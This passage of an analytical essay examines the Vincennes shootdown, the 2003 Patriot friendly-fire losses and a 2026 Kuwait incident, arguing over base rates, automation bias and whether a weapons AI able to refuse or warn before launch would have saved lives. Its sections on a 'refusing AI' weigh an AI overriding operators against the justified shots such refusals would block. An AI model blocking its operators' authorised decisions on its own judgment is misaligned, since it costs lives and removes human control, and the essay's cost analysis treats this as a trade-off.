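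Some of the evidence for distorted reading is weaker than it looks. Fogarty noticed that 7,800 feet was the airliner's real altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, while it was falling. Some of the crew may have read their screens correctly but later misremembered when they saw that number. The petty officer reported the descent over an internal circuit that isn't on the list of those the ship taped, so the account of what he said and when depends on testimony. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer may have called out only the shrinking distance in miles, and that colleagues could have heard "fifteen, thirteen, eleven" as thousands of feet.

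Another explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft after a track number was reassigned. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides had given it. The number 4474 passed to an American jet more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and got an accurate answer about the jet, which was descending towards its carrier at 450 knots. Dotterway (1992) reached a similar view in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, by statistically comparing the crew's recollections with the recorded data. She concluded that stress mattered less than the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart, which persisted because nothing corrected it. She also interviewed Rogers, who had an obvious interest in this explanation.

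Fogarty rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But someone could still have used the old number, and his timeline shows a sailor on the Vincennes selecting track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots. The system dropped that track 40 seconds later, probably before the last reports of a descent reached Rogers. The mix-up could therefore explain the wrong speed and the earlier reports, but it explains less well the later ones, which came just before he fired.

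### What the captain of USS Sides saw

USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, heard the aircraft reported as an F-14 but judged it no threat. He told the inquiry that its path would not bring it close to his ship, that he had considered what an F-14 could do against ships, that his crew had detected no radar signals from it, and that earlier flights had been harmless. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his sailors had thought the airliner was a regular Iran Air flight. They said they had told the officer in charge, who didn't remember being told.

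Carlson's judgement shows that the information available at the time was good enough to raise serious doubt. He had a less advanced ship and received the same false report from the Vincennes, so the report alone did not make the mistake inevitable.

The comparison can't show that Rogers would have made the right decision if he had been as calm as Carlson. The airliner was flying almost straight at the Vincennes but past the Sides, and Carlson was not in a gun battle. Three of Carlson's reasons for leaving the plane alone would also have applied to a real F-14, which might have been heading elsewhere, poorly armed against ships and flying with its radar off. They were better reasons to hold fire than to conclude that the plane was an airliner, and he gave them after everyone knew that it was. The two ships differed in equipment, captain, position and workload, so one comparison can't show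 which difference mattered most.

Cox writes that Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner but didn't tell Rogers, because he assumed the Vincennes had a better radar picture. Rogers had taken tactical command of the Sides at 06:51, so he was entitled to ask Carlson for his view. Meanwhile, the Vincennes's computer was sending the airliner's correct altitude to other ships over a data link. The message it sent at 06:53 gave the altitude as 10,500 feet.

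### Stress, software or the captain's conduct

In his report, Fogarty treats the shootdown mainly as an honest mistake made under stress. He finds no negligence, says Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly over a battle, and writes that Aegis, the ship's combat system, "functioned as designed".

Jeffrey Ding would not take that as clearing the software, because he argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who use it. Armed forces usually buy software through a waterfall process, in which contractors fix the requirements before they design, build and test the system. Sailors or soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding says this causes accidents in three ways: confusing displays stay in the product, nobody discovers how crews will use it, and known faults go unrepaired. He cites a study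 of military aviation accidents that put 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

Ding contrasts his theory with two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail whatever anyone does. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations counter that experienced crews with a strong safety culture can run such systems safely. Ding objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after the armed forces put a system into service. His four cases include the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

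Details in the Department of Defense report support him. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used couldn't show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read it off a smaller display and watch the numbers change to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The IFF setting that caused the false identification didn't follow the aircraft the operator had selected. Fogarty recommended changes to both. Under pressure, the air-warfare coordinator pressed the wrong button five times after the system prompted him to select a weapon.

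A better display would have made the aircraft's altitude easier to check, but poor design can't be the whole explanation. The officer Rogers trusted to judge the air threat had the correct altitude on a display in front of him and didn't look. He told the inquiry that he relied on people he knew. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, blamed this partly on Rogers's decision to put his best air-warfare officer beside him and leave a less experienced one in the coordinator's usual post. Crist wrote that this "in effect denied a double check" on the reports.

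Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, puts more weight on the captain's conduct. He describes Rogers as unusually aggressive and says Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role. On the morning of the shootdown, Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station before a superior ordered it back. When the helicopter's crew reported gunfire, he turned round again at full speed and entered Iranian waters. The gunboat had fired about ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, and Cox thinks they were probably a warning. The admiral who let Rogers attack the boats didn't know the Vincennes was in Iranian waters.

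If the ship had stayed away, its crew would have had no battle to distract them and less reason to think a fighter was coming to help the gunboats. The captain's conduct suggests an earlier and easier point for a machine to intervene, though it doesn't explain why his crew reported that the airliner was descending. An automatic block would have been hard to justify, because Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, and those rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters in some circumstances. But software that compared the ship's position with a chart could have shown the admiral where it was. About 28 minutes passed between the report of gunfire and the first shot at the boats, far longer than anyone had to judge the airliner.

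### Would a refusing AI have stopped the launch?

Grimal and Pollard suggest that a system able to refuse might have prevented the shootdown. That depends on which information the system used. A system that relied on the ship's labels would probably have approved the shot, because the aircraft was marked "F-14", was ignoring warnings and was flying towards the ship. The recorded data, however, showed a steady climb along a civil corridor with a civil-type code, half an hour after a scheduled departure.

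That pattern fits an airliner much better than an attack, but crews had been warned that a suicide attacker might behave normally until the last moment. An AI would also need to estimate how common each kind of flight was. Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday. Iranian fighters had flown 25 patrols in the first half of June, nearly two a day, and the newly arrived F-14s added one a day. If every patrol is treated as an attack, three patrols for every ten airliners give starting odds of 3 to 10. A threshold of 89% requires odds of about 8 to 1, so the other evidence would have to favour an attack by about 26 to 1. The gun battle was some evidence of an attack, but the climb and the civil-type code were evidence against it. On these figures, an AI that used the formula and the recorded data would have refused to fire.

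Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied a much lower standard. He wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker even without the F-14 label. An AI built to that standard would have let him fire on the same data. Better sensors would have changed the outcome only if they could prove that the aircraft was harmless. Grimal and Pollard's claim therefore depends on someone setting a higher threshold for aircraft that may carry passengers.

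### The missing check

The ship's computer had the correct altitude, but neither the crew nor the software checked it against Captain Rogers's order to fire. A useful check could have been much simpler than an AI that judges intentions. When Rogers turned the key, the system would have compared the aircraft's label with its recorded data and told him of any conflict before launching. On 3 July the message could have been: "Track 4131 is climbing through 12,000 feet. Label says F-14, but only a Mode III code on record." This is passive refusal, and Rogers could still have fired by turning the key again.

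The computer could have detected the conflict over the label, because a sailor had attached "F-14" to the track. It couldn't have detected the reports of a descent, because people made them over their headsets. Modern speech software could transcribe such reports, but it would be safer to announce an aircraft's altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending, before every shot at it. The announcement would have to reach the captain directly. Rogers's own display was showing the gunboats, and he was relying on what he heard.

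There was enough time:

- The F-14 label conflicted with the recorded code from about 06:50, more than three minutes before Rogers turned the key.
- The final reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.
- The crew took another 17 seconds to launch after he turned the key.

A computer can compare a label with a record in a fraction of a second, and a person can hear the result in about five seconds. The check could have run during the 17 seconds without delaying the launch. Even if it had added ten seconds, the aircraft would have come only about 1.1 miles closer, and the ship would have launched its missiles when the aircraft was about 9 miles away instead of 10.

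The extra mile would have carried some risk. Rogers believed that his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 miles of the ship, which would have taken it more than another minute. A Maverick missile could reach the ship from up to 13 miles away, but the aircraft was already inside that range when Rogers turned the key. Cox writes that the Americans had no intelligence that Iran had fitted F-14s with anti-ship missiles, although they thought it possible.

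It's less certain that Rogers would have listened. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the issue. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Rogers's behaviour supports Crist and Fogarty. At 20 miles he had permission to fire and an adviser urging him to do so, but he waited because one piece of evidence was missing. He might well have held fire again if he had been told that the evidence was contradictory.

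### How often it would block a justified shot

The check interrupts a shot only when the crew's label or reports conflict with the data. It doesn't require an attacker to send a military code. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 sent no IFF code, and the check would not have protected them unless someone had claimed that they did. However, it would interrupt a justified shot if the crew were right about the attack but wrong about a detail.

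Nobody has measured how often that happens. Suppose it happens in 10 of every 100 justified shots, and the captain wrongly gives way in a fifth of those cases. The check then blocks 2 justified shots in 100, which leads to 74 deaths if each attacker kills 37 sailors, as on the Stark. Suppose the check also stops half of the mistaken shots that crews would otherwise fire at airliners with 290 people on board, saving an average of 145 lives for each such shot. The check then saves more lives than it loses if crews would otherwise fire on at least one airliner for every 200 or so justified shots.

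Under a stricter rule, the AI would refuse to fire on any aircraft climbing along a civil corridor and transmitting a civil-type code. This might stop 90% of mistaken shots at airliners. But if 10 out of 100 attackers fit that description, the rule would also block 10 justified shots, and 370 people would die as a result.

| Check | Justified shots blocked, per 100 | Mistaken shots at airliners stopped | Saves lives if there is at least one mistaken shot per |
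|---|---|---|---|
| Compare labels and reports with the data | 2 | 50% | 200 justified shots |
| Refuse to fire on anything flying like an airliner | 10 | 90% | 70 justified shots |

Both rules need accurate data. The Vincennes had it, but the Patriot batteries of 2003 did not, because their software misclassified aircraft. An enemy who learns of the stricter rule can also exploit it by imitating an airliner. If half of all attackers did so, the rule would block half of all justified shots, and would save lives overall only if crews would otherwise fire on at least one airliner for every 14 justified shots. The simpler check gives an attacker much less to imitate, because it depends on whether the ship's own crew has made a mistake.

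## How often the alarm is true: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, American Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq erred by believing their computers. The computers misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as enemy missiles, and Patriots shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. Checking the crew's label against the computer's data would not have saved these aircraft, because the wrong label came from the computer.

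The Patriot batteries had to detect a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. When attacks are that rare, software that seldom makes a mistake can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

### What the computer decides and what it leaves to the crew

A Patriot battery's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies it. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains that the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. A ballistic missile climbs and then falls steeply on its target. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so it threatens the battery itself. Two soldiers in a truck-mounted cabin see the classification as a symbol on their screens and can call up more data about the track, such as its speed.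 A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

How much the soldiers then decide depends on the operating mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. An inattentive crew can therefore miss a real threat in semi-automatic mode or let the system fire at the wrong target in automatic mode. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

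Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the computer has far more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because people can't carry out every step of a ballistic missile engagement in time. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is all or nothing, so once it is on, the crew has few chances to influence what the system does.

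### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed the battery's crew a missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

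The RAF's inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised, found faults in both the Patriot and the Tornado. Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because it lost power. There was a procedure for flying without a working IFF, but the airmen had no reason to use it because no warning had appeared in the cockpit.

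Other failures were human and organisational. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, so the battery could query only the encrypted Mode 4. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that this left the battery with a single source of identification, which failed. But if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

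The crew's own mistake was to fire too soon. The RAF inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds, but only in a passing remark about ballistic missiles. The RAF figure is probably better, because the inquiry had statements from American witnesses.

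With a minute available, delaying the shot might well have saved the Tornado. An AI able to refuse would have needed to know that the battery had tried only one kind of IFF, and to treat the lack of a reply as weak evidence that the object was hostile. It could have kept checking the track while the crew called the neighbouring battery, and still left time to fire if the object kept behaving like a missile.

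### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but he assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database.

The pilot's warning seems to have been correct, but he was wrong about whose radar it was. It is less clear whether the Patriot's computer had already misclassified the F-16. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists the case among three friendly-fire incidents but doesn't explain why the battery was tracking the plane. When the F/A-18 went down the following week, CBS News called it the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, which suggests that the computer had misclassified the F-16 too.

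Up to 62 American and allied Patriot units were in the region, so a radar warning was weak evidence of an enemy. An AI on the aircraft could have refused the shot without judging anyone's intentions. It would have needed only an up-to-date list of friendly batteries, similar to the no-strike list that the gunship crew lacked at Kunduz.

### The Navy F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on US Central Command's summary of its inquiry. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion command post, which marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The matching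 reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two interceptors.

Hawley describes the last step differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. When the missile appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

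*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version of the order. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery until shortly before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for the event itself. They told him that the screen showed a missile launched from Iraq and about to land on the battery. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone pressed it.

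That tab might not have helped. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false track and there was no missile. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, has its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile. If Hawley is right, the tab would have shown the speed of the false track, which could have been as fast as a missile's. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so recordings can't settle the question.

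The false track was a machine error. The officer's order was a human error, but the standby arrangement made it an easy one to make, because it turned a command to prepare into a command to fire. A gate could have caught the mistake without identifying the aircraft. When the officer gave his order, it would have displayed a warning that readying a launcher would fire at the track, with a prompt to confirm.

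An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command did not punish anyone.

Other crews did refuse to fire. Riggs's sources say that White's companion also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and held fire. The next day, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White. It had lost contact with the command post and was free to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. Crews who no longer trusted their screens might also have ignored a real missile.

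### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened Patriot-protected areas during the 30 days of the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy, although its own figures give nearly 4,600 to one.

In a 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements were fratricides. He counted 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. He left out the F-16, since no Patriot fired at it, and the false alarms that crews ignored. The 18% is therefore the share of engagements that were mistaken, not the share of alarms that were false or the chance that a sortie would end in a shootdown, which was about one in 20,000. It is also a rough figure, because with only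 11 engagements the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

The share of alarms that are true depends on how many missiles and aircraft there are, and how often the software is right about each:

share true = (missiles × recognition rate) / (missiles × recognition rate + sorties × misreading rate)

This example assumes that the software recognises 95% of missiles and misreads one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Neither rate comes from Patriot data. On average, nine missiles would then produce 8.55 true alarms and 41,000 sorties would produce 4.1 false ones, so about 68% of alarms would be true. If the software misread one sortie in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms on average, and only about 17% of all alarms would be true.

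| Missiles | Sorties misread (assumed) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.55 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.55 | 41 | 17% |
| 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 85.5 | 41 | 68% |

Software that is 99.9% accurate on friendly aircraft would have been wrong in five alarms out of six. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, the same software would have been right in about two alarms out of three. A manufacturer's test of how often the software misreads an aircraft therefore can't show how far to trust an alarm in a particular war.

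A misreading rate also means little unless it is clear whether it is a share of sorties or of observations. The Board pointed out that about 60 batteries could each have observed the same aircraft, so there were millions of possible observations. If every battery saw every sortie, one misreading per 10,000 sorties would be one per 600,000 observations.

### Should a battery fire when most alarms are false?

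Under the threshold formula, firing can be the right choice even when most alarms are false. Suppose each misread aircraft carries two people and the battery fires at every alarm. If 17% of alarms are true, firing saves lives overall only if the average missile would otherwise kill more than about ten people. If 68% are true, that threshold falls to about one. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people, so counting only deaths, firing could be justified even at 17%.

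But at a true-alarm rate of 17%, the coalition would have shot down 41 of its own aircraft in a month. No air force would keep flying with such losses, and the formula includes only deaths, not the loss of air support. The crew can also often check before firing. Suppose that checking the track's speed rules out nine in ten of the aircraft misread as missiles, and never rules out a real missile. False alarms would then fall from 41 to about four, and the share of remaining alarms that are true would rise from 17% to 68%.

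The calculation overstates the chance that the alarm that killed the Tornado's crew was true, because all the true alarms it counts were for ballistic missiles. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a Central Command spokeswoman said in April 2003 that Iraq had launched two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and a cruise missile. She listed no anti-radiation missiles. If her list was complete, every alarm for an anti-radiation missile in that war was false, however good the software was. The Patriot crew couldn't have known that on the third night, but planners could have told them that such an attack was unlikely.

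Failure to answer IFF was weak evidence that an object was a missile, for the same reason. If the IFF set had failed on 1% of sorties, 410 aircraft and nine missiles would not have answered, so only about 2% of the objects that failed to answer would have been missiles. The true failure rate may have been higher, since the Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and had done so in many exercises.

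In the F/A-18 shootdown, the crews relied on agreement between batteries, which is strong evidence only if the batteries make mistakes independently. Suppose the software misreads one sortie in 1,000. Two independent batteries would both misread the same sortie only once in a million, so more than 99% of the alarms they shared would be true. But if whatever makes one battery misread a sortie also affects the other, the second report adds nothing, and the share of alarms that are true stays at 17%. Patriot batteries run the same software, and Hawley blames interference between radar signals, which could affect several batteries at once. An AI that treated their reports as independent evidence would have become more confident without good reason, as the crews did.

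Some false alarms don't involve an aircraft at all. Before the invasion, Riggs saw missile tracks appear on Patriot screens in Kuwait when nothing was there, and he reports that hundreds appeared during the war. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, only about 4% of the tracks were real. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* also found at least 60 false missile alarms in the 1991 war, not counting the false targets that Patriots detected.

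Firing at a phantom can kill someone if friendly aircraft are nearby. As the F/A-18 case shows, an interceptor with its own seeker may lock onto something else when it finds nothing at the expected spot. The threshold of about 1% for an unmanned missile in the earlier example assumed that firing at a phantom would waste only an interceptor, so the threshold has to be higher where friendly aircraft are nearby.

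### Why the crews trusted the computer

In his 2007 report, Hawley argues that the Army had trained its crews in a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". The RAF inquiry described the training in nearly the same words. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training never included the warnings. Instructors drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them judgement, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key posts.

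He calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations. He doesn't much blame the soldiers, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. He also doesn't think putting a person at the console solves the problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

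Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the diagnosis. The evidence from Riggs partly supports it. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and the Army admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the units in Kuwait, which fits Hawley's account of known faults that went unreported. But the crews that held fire on 2 and 3 April had much the same training, so training alone didn't decide the outcome. Those crews had more time, or had just learned that the system could be wrong.

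Recent experimental evidence also suggests that soldiers can resist bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample had all attended university and were no older than 25. Each person had to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail:

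1. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told whether they were right.
2. They then judged ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.
3. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.
4. They could keep their answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

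Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate for tested and untested advisers.

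The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The adjustment for skill partly addresses these problems. The study also does not show that West Point's training caused the difference.

The study also reports algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice, at about 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. Those figures are probably too high, since the number of trials suggests that they include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI.

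Patriot crews were in a harder position than the cadets. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, while a Patriot operator might go months without seeing a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people rely more on automation that is consistently accurate. The cadets' sensible habit of trusting well-tested systems could also have misled them in Kuwait, where commanders were praising Patriot's tests. The crews lacked information about the cases in which those tests had gone badly.

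### The case for leaving the system on automatic

Patriot did its main job in 2003. It fired interceptors at all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board was confident that it intercepted eight and thought it probably intercepted the ninth. None of the missiles killed anyone or did any damage. The Board called the missile defence "a substantial success". It conceded that the targets were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But crews had to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons, which made the task harder.

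The batteries also held fire correctly. Central Command's spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that the batteries let six other Iraqi missiles pass because of where the missiles were going to land. The computer could predict the point of impact well, so its prediction was a good reason not to shoot.

Supporters of automatic fire can argue that more caution might have caused more deaths than the shootdowns did. Suppose an extra human check had lowered the chance of stopping each missile by ten percentage points. On average, 0.9 more missiles would have got through. If each would have killed four people, that is 3.6 deaths, more than the three airmen killed in the shootdowns. If each would have killed 28, it is about 25 deaths.

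This is a good argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but it does little to excuse the loss of the Tornado. None of the nine interceptions depended on shooting quickly at anti-radiation missiles, so the Army could have required a second check before firing at those without letting any ballistic missiles through. Despite the successful interceptions, the Board recommended more control by operators, writing that the automatic design suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

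### What changed afterwards, and the cost

The first change, putting launchers on standby, helped to cause the second shootdown. After that shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery now needed permission for each engagement. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles. If permission had come too late to stop one missile as deadly as the Scud that hit Dhahran, the restriction would have led to 28 deaths, over nine times as many as the shootdowns caused. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

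The Army later found a better alternative to standby. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. This avoids the problem the officer faced on 2 April, but consent takes time. If each consent takes five seconds and 20 missiles arrive within a minute, one operator can approve only 12 shots. Hawley accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who insist on approving every engagement, and that crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much.

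Other changes aimed to provide better information. The Army tested a larger command post for each battalion, to give the people deciding on a launch more information, as long as they could still decide in time. The RAF's commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures make mistaken shots less likely without requiring a battery to hold fire on a real missile.

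Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003.

Atherton reports that crews still typically leave the Patriot system on automatic against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, so part of the problem remains. In 2003 the computers misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Army requires a person to decide whether to fire on aircraft, but this rule works only after the computer has classified them as aircraft.

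## Whether a missed attack makes the next mistaken shootdown likelier

An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters the next morning. The order of events suggests that people who have just failed to stop an attack become too ready to fire at the next possible threat. If so, an AI that can refuse to fire would be most useful in the days after a loss, when the crew's judgement would be least reliable.

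But a loss can also be a good reason to fire sooner, because it shows that the enemy is attacking and can get through. The relevant claim is narrower than that a loss makes crews fire sooner. It is that a recent loss, or the fear of one, makes them more willing to fire than the danger warrants.

### How much a loss should change

The threshold formula accounts for a loss in two ways. One is through the base rate, because the crew need less evidence to reach the same threshold when attacks become more common.

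Suppose a missed attack would kill 37 sailors and a mistaken shootdown would kill 290 airline passengers. To minimise expected deaths, the crew should fire only if the aircraft is at least 89% likely to be an attacker. If one track in 1,000 near the ship is an attacker and the rest are airliners, the evidence has to favour an attack by about 7,800 to 1 to reach that threshold. If attacks increase until one track in 100 is hostile, about 780 to 1 is enough. But a crew shaken by a missed attack might act as if one track in ten were hostile, and fire when the evidence favours an attack by only 71 to 1. With one track in 100 actually hostile, the aircraft would then be only about 42% likely to be an attacker.

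A missed attack can also make a mistaken shootdown likelier by raising M, the expected harm from wrongly holding fire, if it shows that the other defences are weaker than commanders thought. Suppose a track is either a jet-powered drone that would kill six people or a friendly jet with two people on board. If commanders believe their other defences stop nine drones in ten, M is 0.6 and the threshold for firing is about 77%. If an attack convinces them that those defences stop only half, M rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 40%.

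Fear, grief and the prospect of blame don't belong in either calculation. But they may affect a crew, and an outsider who knows only that the crew fired can't tell whether it did so out of fear or because it had correctly updated its estimates.

### Port Shuaiba, 1 March

The Army had moved the six soldiers' logistics unit from a larger base to a commercial port days before the war, to spread out its forces. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7:00 when a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38, and the drone hit their headquarters just before 10:00. These times come from an Army report that the Associated Press obtained in December, as reported in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). In CBS News' *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account* (2026), survivors put the all-clear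 at about 9:15 and the strike 30 minutes later.

Army investigators found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected the drone. It was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the building, according to News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026), which cites The Washington Post.

Survivors question whether the port had any drone defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the drone a "squirter", meaning one that slipped through, and the Army report says every American base in Kuwait had "layered" defences. But one soldier told the Army's investigators that he knew of no air defence at the port, and another told CBS News that the port's ability to stop drones was "none". The Associated Press had earlier reported that the only cover came from a Patriot system, poorly suited to shooting down drones, near the larger base.

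Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) wrote to US Central Command, citing press reports that the command had too few counter-drone systems to send one to the port. Hegseth had told her that nobody had denied a request for one. Democratic lawmakers opened their own inquiry because they doubted that the Army could review itself objectively, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers will investigate Iranian attack that killed 6 U.S. troops* (2026).

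The attack on Port Shuaiba may therefore have succeeded because there were no weapons there to stop it. Even by the Army's account, there was no track for anyone to hesitate over. The missed engagement was not a false refusal, so a lower threshold for firing would have made no difference. Keeping the soldiers in their bunkers for another half hour might have saved them.

### The three F-15Es, 2 March

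CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) puts the shootdown at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March. That was 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, about 21 hours after the drone strike. Some reports made the gap seem much shorter. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal source who said the shootdown came "shortly after" a wave of drones that included the one at the port. The US Eastern date may have added to the confusion, because it puts both events on 1 March.

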